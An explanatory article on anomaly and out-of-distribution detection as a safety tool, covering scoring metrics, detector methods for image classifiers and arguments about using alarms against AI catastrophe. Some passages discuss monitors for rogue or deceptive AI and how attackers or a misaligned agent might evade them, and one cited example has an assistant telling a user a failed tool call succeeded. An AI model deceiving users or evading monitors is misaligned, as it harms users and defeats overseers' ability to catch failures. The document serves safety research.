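# Anomaly and out-of-distribution detection as a safety mechanism for machine learning

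## What a detector does and how it is scored

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for inputs or events that differ markedly from what is normal. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a closely related task in machine learning, looks for inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data or have different statistics. Both are useful for safety because a trained model tends to be reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data. A detector that flags other inputs can raise an alarm, make the system refuse, or hand the decision to a person. Such detectors already monitor card payments, logins and company networks, and researchers have proposed them for medical software, self-driving cars and language models. It is much less clear whether their alarms lower the risk of catastrophe or mainly catch harmless change.

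A neural network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will label a picture of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", because it has no other outputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and point out that the label may come with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs.

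The reason lies in the last step of the computation. The network produces one number per class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With logits $a$ for cat and $b$ for dog,

$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}.$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves no room for "neither". They depend only on the gap between $a$ and $b$, and the odds in favor of the higher-scoring class grow exponentially with that gap. A gap of 3 gives 95% confidence, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network that reads handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows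 that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give confident answers far from their training data. Their logits are piecewise linear in the input, so each logit eventually follows a straight line as the input moves in any one direction, and the gap between two such lines usually keeps growing.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

An anomaly is a single input or event that differs markedly from what is normal, whether or not the source of the data has changed. A very unusual cat photographed by the usual camera is an anomaly. An OOD input comes from a changed source and need not look strange by itself. Novelty detection looks for inputs that fit no training category, often so that someone can study them or add them to the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that people who work on novelty detection treat such inputs as a resource,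 while those who work on anomaly detection tend to treat them as faults or fraud.

Researchers use these terms loosely, though. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, explain that for a model of cats, a dog would be an anomaly, a rare cat breed an outlier and a new cat breed a novelty. They then drop the distinction because much the same methods detect all three. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead distinguish novelty detection, which starts from clean training data, from anomaly detection, which has to cope with training data that may already contain abnormal cases.

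The confusion over terms is partly historical. Ruff and colleagues trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the 19th century, and Salehi and colleagues quote a definition of an outlier from 1969. The term "OOD detection" appeared only in 2017, and the fields then developed largely apart.

What has changed matters more for safety. A covariate shift changes what inputs look like but not their correct labels, as when the cat-and-dog classifier receives sketches or photos taken through a dirty lens. A semantic shift brings kinds of input for which the model has no correct answer, such as the aeroplane. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the usual formal definitions. Under covariate shift, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is its label. Under semantic shift, the test labels do not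 overlap with the training labels. Researchers also distinguish near from far OOD inputs. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near and an aeroplane is far. Near inputs are generally harder to detect.

Researchers agree that a detector should flag the aeroplane, but they disagree about the sketch. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found no consensus in the literature on covariate shift, and objected that treating it as OOD contradicts the aim of building models that generalise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image detectors, takes the same position, on the grounds that a blurry dog is still a dog. In a high-risk task such as reading medical images, however, a cautious designer may want the model to reject anything that departs from its training data.

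Existing detectors do not reliably separate semantic shift from covariate shift. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues collected 31,807 pictures of 637 new kinds of object, chosen to resemble in style the photographs in ImageNet, a standard training collection. At similar visual distances from the training images, recent detectors responded more strongly to covariate shift than to the new objects. In one case, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but moved the picture's rank on two detectors by 38% and 40% towards the unfamiliar end. The distinction can also be unclear. Suppose a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles is shown a cat. If the classifier in effect separates animals from vehicles, the cat is just an odd-looking animal, and the shift could equally well be called covariate or semantic.

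### A score, a threshold and an action

Whatever the method, a detector computes a number $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and raises an alarm if $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The alarm then triggers some action.

The score can be as simple as the classifier's lack of confidence in its own label. Another common choice uses activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while processing an input. If $z$ is the list of activations for a new input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations on training data, then the Mahalanobis distance is

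$$S(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Being 3 units off centre adds little to the distance in a direction where the training data typically vary by 10, but a lot where they vary by 0.5. For text, a detector can use perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is under a language model, per word or word fragment. In all these cases, a higher score means a more anomalous input. Some papers, including that of Li and colleagues, use the opposite scale, which can be converted by changing the sign.

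A designer can set the threshold $t$ without any examples of anomalies. They can run the detector on normal inputs, decide what share of them may trigger false alarms (say 1%), and set $t$ at the score that only this share exceeds. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, call the choice of threshold safety-critical. This makes sense because the threshold has to be in place before anyone knows what the anomalies will look like.

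After an alarm, the system can log the input for later review, warn the user, refuse to answer, or defer, which means handing the decision to a human or a safer fallback. The survey by Yang and colleagues mentions a food classifier that rejects selfies and a car that alerts the driver and gives back control. The harm from a false alarm varies widely between such settings. A needless log entry wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, while a needless handover on a motorway could cause a crash. Deferring to a human also requires that someone is available and has time to act.

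A detector can also judge a batch of inputs instead of one at a time. Ruff and colleagues describe group anomalies, sets of data points that are abnormal together although each member may be normal alone. Suppose half the photographs sent to the classifier are normally cats, but only 20 of the latest 100 are. The expected count is 50, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 20 is six standard deviations too low. The source has changed, even though every picture may be ordinary. A batch test can thus detect changes that no single score would reveal. However, it does not identify which input to refuse, it gives no result until the batch is full, and one aeroplane among ten thousand pets will hardly change its statistics.

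### Ten photographs and five measures

Suppose a detector attached to the cat-and-dog classifier gives ten photographs these scores.

| Photograph | Status | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | anomaly | 0.95 |
| Dog in a raincoat | normal | 0.92 |
| Teapot | anomaly | 0.90 |
| Lorry | anomaly | 0.70 |
| Blurred cat | normal | 0.60 |
| Cat in poor light | normal | 0.40 |
| Fox | anomaly | 0.35 |
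| Dog on a lawn | normal | 0.30 |
| Cat on a sofa | normal | 0.20 |
| Dog on a lead | normal | 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the top five photographs raise an alarm. Recall is the share of true anomalies (or, in other uses, true failures) that raise an alarm. Here it is 3 of 4, or 75%, because the detector misses the fox. The false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, here 2 of 6, or 33%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are anomalies, and it drops sharply when anomalies are rare. Accuracy is also of little use when anomalies are rare because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel observe, a detector that never raises an alarm will still score very well.

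Those figures depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.93, only the aeroplane triggers an alarm, so there are no false alarms and precision is 100%, but recall drops to 25%. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Pairing each anomaly in the list with each normal photograph gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The aeroplane outscores all six normal photographs, the teapot and the lorry outscore five each, and the fox outscores three. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

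A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Real detectors can score close to chance even on inputs that people easily recognise as different. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

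A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many foreign images at a given threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector called ODIN on several foreign collections, using one threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of normal images. It missed 4% of the images in a collection of everyday photographs and 51% in a collection of house numbers. Yet the AUROC for the house numbers was 0.90, the border between "good" and "excellent" on an informal scale from Hendrycks and Gimpel. For an alarm that has to work at one threshold, the miss rate at that threshold matters more than the AUROC.

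FPR95, which is meant to meet this need, is the false alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalies. With four anomalies in the list, 95% means all of them, so the threshold must fall just below the fox's score of 0.35. Three of the six normal photographs then also raise an alarm, so FPR95 is 50%.

The name FPR95 is also used for a second quantity. The definition above treats anomalies as the positive class, as does *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, treats normal inputs as positive. Its FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. With the same scores for the ten photographs, the detector would have to accept the dog in the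 raincoat, and it would then miss three of the four anomalies, giving an FPR95 of 75%.

The published figures invite confusion. For the simple confidence-based detector on one standard set of small photographs, Liang and colleagues report 34.7% and Hendrycks and colleagues 34.9%. The first is a share of foreign images let through, the second a share of normal images wrongly flagged. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) complains that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions without explanation. Before comparing two FPR95 figures, one has to check which class each paper calls positive. (The AUROC is the same either way.)

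### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

None of these metrics measures harm. In the list of photographs, the aeroplane and the teapot count as successes, though neither picture is harmful. Some researchers instead judge a detector by how many of the model's errors it catches, but errors can be harmless too.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to monitor conversations with a language model. A guard model, which is a classifier trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations, judges whether a conversation is safe, while an OOD detector judges whether it is unlike what the detector has seen before. The hope is that the OOD detector will catch harms the guard model misses, because nobody can label examples of a harm that nobody has foreseen. In one of the paper's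 examples, every function call (a request by the assistant to an outside program) in the training data succeeded and was labelled "safe". Later a call failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked. The guard model passed the conversation, but the OOD detector flagged the unfamiliar error. This example makes the method look somewhat better than it is. On a whole test set of such deceptions, one guard model caught 0.6%, and adding a Mahalanobis detector raised this only to 2.7%.

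Harmless inputs can also be unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili and set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would be flagged. The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations, but with the Mahalanobis detector added, the system flagged 98.4% of them. These flags correctly identify unfamiliar inputs, but they are false alarms if treated as warnings of danger. Conversely, a request for help with fraud that is worded like hundreds in the training data would get a low detector score, however much damage the answer might do.

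## The proposal to use anomaly alarms against catastrophe

The safety argument for such alarms began with accidents, meaning harm that AI systems cause without anyone intending it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) set out five research problems about such accidents. One is distributional change, where a model learns from one distribution of inputs, $p_0$, and must then work on another, $p^*$. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot has learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well, and it does damage with them in an office. The robot might also try to wash a pet with soap if it had never met one before. In a more serious example, an agent managing a power grid wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of power and overloads the grid.

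Much of the danger comes from the model's confidence, because a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence may never reach the doctor who would have corrected it. Safety checks that are themselves trained models can fail in the same silent way. Amodei and colleagues therefore ask that a model often perform well on $p^*$ and that there be a signal when it performs badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a human.

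That signal could be an estimate of the model's error rate in the new setting instead of a novelty score. Under covariate shift, one can compute this estimate by weighting each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that a kind of input ten times as common in the new setting counts ten times as much. The estimate becomes very unstable when the two distributions are far apart, and checking that the labels have stayed the same requires labels from the new setting. Another approach, unsupervised risk estimation, infers the error rate from unlabelled data by making assumptions about how errors are distributed. This would suit safety better than novelty detection because harmless novelty would not trigger an alarm, but its accuracy depends on those assumptions.

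Amodei and colleagues largely left open how a system should respond to an alarm. Asking a human is a natural choice, but it may be unclear what to ask, and an emergency may leave no time to ask. They knew of methods for falling back on conservative behaviour, but of no work that combined them with OOD detection. They also wrote that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge than that of small ones, and they made no strong claim about catastrophe.

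### Early warning and novel misuse

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made a broader proposal in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They argued first by analogy with high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers with very few accidents. Similar organisations may one day operate powerful machine learning systems, and anomaly detectors could warn their staff of hazards.

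Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, had already applied this analogy to AI. The analogy comes from a dispute about whether major accidents are avoidable. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that sufficiently complex systems will have catastrophic accidents whatever their operators do. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others responded by studying organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents. These organisations investigate every known failure and near miss, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several interpretations of the same event, keep a small group constantly aware of what the system is doing, practise improvising, and let anyone halt operations. Dietterich concluded that AI systems should likewise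 check their own behaviour, their human team and their surroundings for anomalies and near misses.

The analogy supports using alarms to learn from incidents better than it supports using them to stop incidents. Much of the benefit in these organisations comes slowly. For example, someone reports an odd reading, engineers find a worn part, and the plant is safer the next month. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends a similar routine for AI, in which reports of near misses lead to better tests, interfaces and guidance for operators. An alarm that comes too late for one incident can still help in this way, but an alarm that has to stop an incident already under way must be much faster and more accurate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, but adds that AI will need practices beyond theirs.

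Dietterich's main example shows that an alarm's usefulness depends heavily on who receives it. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms. He called this a false alarm rate of 91.3%, though that figure is the share of alarms that were false, which means a precision of 8.7%. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with this by having people check every alarm, but an officer using the same software in a body camera during a gunfight could not. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability.

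The second argument of Hendrycks and colleagues concerns misuse. Malicious users have a reason to try new strategies, because familiar ones are easier to identify and block. When a detector flags a new strategy, it can trigger a fail-safe policy and send the case to a human. The argument has a gap, because a strategy can differ from known attacks and still look like ordinary use, and an attacker who expects an anomaly detector has reason to look ordinary. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that attackers may use machine learning to evade detection.

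They also say that detectors need high recall and a low false alarm rate, because people who receive too many false alarms stop heeding them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. They add that operators need possible explanations of how an anomaly arose and a way to triage, meaning to separate negligible nuisances from possible hazards. Meeting these conditions was a distant goal in 2021, when detectors for large-scale images could not even reliably flag random noise. Triage looks like the hardest condition to meet because it requires some knowledge of what is harmful, and the main attraction of anomaly detection was that it might work without such knowledge.

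### The explicit case about existential risk

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* says little about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, Hendrycks explained that this was deliberate, because the paper was for machine learning researchers and he and his co-authors did not want to alienate them. He considered anomaly detection "an indispensable tool" against engineered microorganisms, deceptive or rogue AI systems, and "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them.

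Hendrycks made the case more fully in a 2022 post he co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The post treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Detection does not change the hazard, but it reduces exposure because people can intervene before the problem grows. An advanced detector could serve as a watchdog that spots rogue AI systems well in advance, or as a tripwire for systems not yet considered safe. It could also block unprecedented actions or scan hospitals for new pathogens. The post gives the field its top rating for importance but a middling one for tractability, because detecting image anomalies is among the hardest problems in image understanding.

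These tasks are very different, so success at one would be weak evidence about the others. A detector of pathogens might compare genetic sequences with those of known species, while a watchdog would have to compare an AI system's behaviour with some record of normal behaviour. It is unclear what inputs or normal examples a detector of black balls would use.

The post also lists criticisms, which its writers do not necessarily share:

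- A rogue system may be unstoppable by the time anyone detects it.
- Detection only protects against a dangerous model and does nothing to make the model itself safer. An alarm for deception, for example, does not make a model honest.
- Better detection could make totalitarian rule more feasible.
- More intelligent models may find anomalies easy to detect without special research. The post replies that even a superintelligence would probably not spot every rare event and every new malicious strategy at once.
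- Researchers have paid little attention to anomalies that an adversary designs to escape detection.

The most serious objection is about timing. If the first visible harm is also the decisive one, a watchdog leaves no time to respond. The objection is weaker for harms that build up gradually, and the post does include rogue systems that are already causing harm on a smaller scale.

Critch, in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), doubted the value of the whole field of out-of-distribution robustness, which is broader than detection. He scored its helpfulness to existential safety at 1 out of 10, compared with 8 for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. He argued that companies need robust systems to sell products, so the field will not lack effort. A 2025 review of safety research, *AI Safety for Everyone*, gives this some support, since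 the largest group of papers it covers deals with noise and outliers. Whether commercial progress also lowers risk depends on how companies decide when to release products. If they release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better detectors lead to an earlier release but not a safer system. If they weigh reliability against speed and cost, better detectors should make the system somewhat safer. Critch did praise Dietterich for considering the institutions around a system.

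Research agendas from 2025 and 2026 give anomaly detection a smaller role. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests using it as a first filter that uses little compute, has high recall and low precision, and passes suspicious cases to slower, more precise checks. People then need not see most of the false alarms, but the later checks cannot catch a case that the filter misses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, mentions anomaly detectors alongside filters and event logs, and warns that monitors are imperfect and open to attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats monitoring more as a way to detect and escalate problems than as a way to reduce risk directly. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) keeps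 OOD detection as a first layer, but adds a second to help people judge the possible consequences of each novel input.

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, still centres a research programme on the idea. He argues that many safety failures come from wrong behaviour in changed conditions, and that an agent should detect such conditions and ask for help or act cautiously. But he does not propose this for catching misaligned agents after deployment, because such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He also excludes failures that already occurred in training, and harms that arise from interactions between agents that each behave safely.

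### Four links from anomaly to averted harm

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break paths to catastrophe into steps and insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. The same applies to preventing a catastrophe with an alarm. Four things have to happen:

- **Appearance:** the dangerous event looks anomalous to the detector.
- **Alarm:** its score exceeds the threshold.
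- **Attention:** a person or a program takes up the alarm.
- **Response:** the action comes in time and works.

If each probability is conditional on the links before it, the chance of averting the harm is their product:

$$P(\text{averted}) = P(\text{appearance}) \times P(\text{alarm}) \times P(\text{attention}) \times P(\text{response}).$$

Suppose an AI system runs a regional power grid, and over several years 100 events occur that would each cause a blackout if nobody intervened. An event counts as anomalous if it has a higher anomaly score than 95% of normal inputs. The operators set the alarm threshold even higher to limit false alarms.

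| Link | Share of events that pass | Events left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 60% | 60 |
| Alarm | 80% | 48 |
| Attention | 75% | 36 |
| Response | 50% | 18 |

The alarm prevents 18 of the 100 blackouts. A perfect detector, with 100% for both appearance and alarm, would prevent only 37 or 38, because the operators would still miss some alarms and fail to act on others in time. The imperfect detector would prevent 36 if every response succeeded. AUROC reflects only appearance, and recall at the chosen threshold reflects appearance and alarm together, but neither measures attention or response.

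The links also affect one another. Suppose the operators lower the threshold so that 95% of the anomalous-looking events raise an alarm, instead of 80%. This produces many more false alarms, so the staff follow up on only half of all alarms. The system then prevents 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.50, or about 14 blackouts in 100, which is fewer than before despite the higher recall.

An automatic fail-safe needs no human attention, and in the example it would prevent 24 blackouts instead of 18. But it also acts on every false alarm. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 0.1% of normal ones trigger an alarm, the fail-safe interrupts the grid needlessly about ten times a day. In its agenda, Google DeepMind considers the drawbacks of shutdown so serious that even high-confidence flags should usually lead to an audit instead. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus describes milder steps,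 such as slowing an agent's use of tools or cutting off its access to sensitive resources, with a kill switch for critical cases.

Doing nothing is not always safe either. If a self-driving system is steering towards a wall, something else has to steer once its commands are blocked. The DeepMind agenda adds that a capable agent may get into situations a simpler fallback system cannot handle, and that an agent planning a harmful action has an incentive to make itself indispensable. The agenda recommends regular drills in which the fallback takes over. The response also has to be fast. In the 2010 Flash Crash, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as an example of a rare event, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

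Anomaly alarms may miss some dangerous events because the inputs look normal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one possible remedy, mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an action when the internal process behind it is abnormal, even if nobody can describe that process. This would first require better ways to divide a network into separate mechanisms.

Finally, the share of events prevented doesn't reflect how much damage each one would do. Suppose that 99 of the 100 blackouts would cost $1 million each and the other would cost $10 billion. The alarm might well fail to prevent the worst one, for instance because an attacker studied the detector or because the failure spread faster than the operators could act. If all 18 prevented blackouts are small ones, the alarm has prevented 18% of the blackouts but less than 0.2% of the damage.

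## Image classifiers: confidence scores and training on outliers

A detector can prevent harm only if it gives dangerous inputs a high score, and researchers have studied this step in detail for image classifiers. They usually train a classifier on one collection of images, mix its normal test images with images from a foreign collection, and check whether the foreign images score higher. A few collections appear in almost every paper. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. ImageNet usually means about a million larger photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The foreign images are mostly harmless scenes, textures, digits or noise.

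Detectors also differ in how much access to the classifier they need. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into those that need only the classifier's outputs, those that also need its gradients (how the output changes as the image changes), and those that need the activations of every layer. Customers who use a model through an online service often get only its outputs, so they may be able to compute only the simplest scores.

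### Confidence and energy

The detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 uses nothing but the classifier's top probability. If $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$, the detector score is

$$S(x) = 1 - \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

In a classifier with three classes, an image with logits (5, 1, 0) has exponentials of 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the top probability is 148.4/152.1, or 0.98, and the detector score is 0.02. For an image with logits (2, 1.5, 1), the exponentials are 7.4, 4.5 and 2.7. The top probability is 0.51 and the score is 0.49. With any threshold between 0.02 and 0.49, the detector flags the second image and passes the first.

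This worked better than the overconfidence of neural networks would suggest. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 against photographs of scenes and 0.97 against random noise, and a CIFAR-100 classifier reached 0.91 and 0.88. An MNIST classifier reached 0.96 against handwritten characters that are not digits and 0.85 against printed ones. Its average confidence on the printed characters was 92%, but the detector still had some success because real digits usually got even higher confidence.

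The same score also detects the classifier's mistakes on normal images, with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. This is useful for safety because a wrong answer can do damage even when the input is familiar. But a blurry cat from a familiar class and an unfamiliar object such as an aeroplane both get low scores, so an operator who gets an alarm can't tell which caused it.

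The top probability also throws information away, because it depends only on the gaps between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also uses their overall level. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)},$$

and higher energy means more anomalous. The logits (5, 1, 0) give an energy of −5.02 and the logits (2, 1.5, 1) give −2.68, so here both detectors rank the two images in the same order. Now consider a third image with logits (2, −2, −3), each exactly 3 lower than those of the first. Its top probability is still 0.98, but its energy is −2.02, the highest of the three. Confidence would pass this image and energy would flag it first.

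A short calculation connects the two scores:

$$\log \max_c p(c \mid x) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x).$$

Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high top logit. The low energy reduces their sum while the high logit raises it, so some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images cancels out. In one example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

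Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six out-of-distribution datasets, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of normal images. At that threshold, the confidence score missed 51% of the out-of-distribution images and the energy score missed 33%. The energy score improved the ranking across all thresholds only slightly, raising the average AUROC from 0.909 to 0.919, and it lowered the AUROC for textures and house numbers.

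The theory behind the score also has a weakness. Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, since training raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of training images. But adding the same number to every logit of an image leaves the ordinary training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not fix the overall level of the logits, which is the information the energy score adds. The score works because networks happen to produce larger logits for familiar images, and it is hard to predict which new inputs will break this pattern.

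### Distances between activations

Another family of detectors looks one step earlier, at the activations from which the network computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built the best-known version from Mahalanobis distance. They first run the training images through the network and record the activations $z$ of the layer just before the logits. They then compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The detector score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class:

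$$S(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c).$$

Having a centre for each class matters because the centre of all the training data may lie in an empty region between the classes.

A small example shows how this differs from confidence. Suppose there are two activations, with cats centred on (0, 0) and dogs on (6, 0). Within each class, the first activation has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25. If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, the classifier's confidence on an input can be calculated from the input's distances to the two centres.

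| Activations | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Detector score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |
| (0, 3) | 36 | 45 | 36 | 99% |
| (−10, 0) | 25 | 64 | 25 | nearly 100% |

The first image lies halfway between cats and dogs. It is ambiguous but not strange, and only the confidence score would flag it. The other two lie far from every training image but much closer to the cats than to the dogs, so the classifier labels them as cats with very high confidence.

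Lee and colleagues tested how well several scores detect images of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, allowing false alarms on 5% of normal images. The confidence score detected 32% of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. ODIN, which rescales the logits before the softmax and nudges each image in the direction that raises the top probability, detected 87%. When Lee and colleagues added a similar nudge to the Mahalanobis method and used a weighted sum of the distances from several layers, it detected 96%.

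The detector's performance depends heavily on how one chooses the weights and the size of the nudge. For the main results, Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 foreign ones from the same collection as the test images, which nobody could do for an unforeseen hazard. They also tried tuning them instead on adversarial images, which are normal images with small changes computed to mislead the classifier. For one CIFAR-100 classifier, recall then fell from 92% to 42% on house numbers and from 91% to 57% on one collection of scenes. ODIN's recall on the house numbers fell from 63% to 12%, below the plain confidence score's 20%. Recall hardly changed for some other pairings, such as a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same scenes, where it went from 99% to 98%. A safety team would not know beforehand which of these cases it faced.

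If people inspect the images flagged by the Mahalanobis method and find a new kind of object, they can add it as a class without retraining the network, by computing the class's mean and updating the covariance. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding 50 new classes one by one to a CIFAR-100 classifier, and it worked better than retraining the last layer on a limited store of old examples.

The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, which often isn't true. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the activations and rejected that assumption. Their detector makes no assumption about shape. It scales the activations of every image to length 1, measures the distance from the new image to every training image, and uses the $k$-th smallest distance as the score:

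$$S(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

With $k = 50$, the paper's setting for CIFAR-10, an image scores low only if at least 50 training images lie close to it, so a few odd training images can't make a strange input look normal. The scaling step is essential because familiar images tend to produce activation vectors with larger magnitudes, so without scaling they can lie far from one another and look anomalous. In an ImageNet test, omitting this step raised the detector's miss rate on foreign images by 61 percentage points.

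### Training on outliers

The detectors above take an ordinary classifier as they find it. Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead trains the classifier to be unsure about images that belong to none of its classes. It needs a large auxiliary collection of such images, and it minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[H(U, p(\cdot \mid x'))\big].$$

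The first term is the usual one and rewards the correct label on normal images. The second applies to the auxiliary outliers $x'$. There $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, and $H$ is the cross-entropy,

$$H(U, p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} \log p(c \mid x').$$

The second loss is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly. For an outlier with logits (5, 1, 0) it is 3.02, for (2, 1.5, 1) it is 1.18, and for three equal logits it is at its minimum, 1.10. Training therefore strongly corrects a confident answer on an outlier but hardly changes a nearly even one. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second loss and was 0.5 in the image experiments. After training, the confidence score again serves as the detector.

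Hendrycks and colleagues took the auxiliary outliers for the small images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection from the web, and removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR. For two classifiers of larger images, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, excluding the 1,000 standard ones. The test anomalies came from other collections, including noise, textures, scenes and icons. The table gives the average FPR95, where a false positive is a normal image flagged as an anomaly.

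| Classifier trained on | Auxiliary outliers | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Tiny Images | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Three text classifiers also improved. Adding outliers at the end of training raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate on normal images only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. When Hendrycks and colleagues used outliers from the start of training instead, the error rate fell to 4.26%. Fifty thousand outliers worked almost as well as the full collection.

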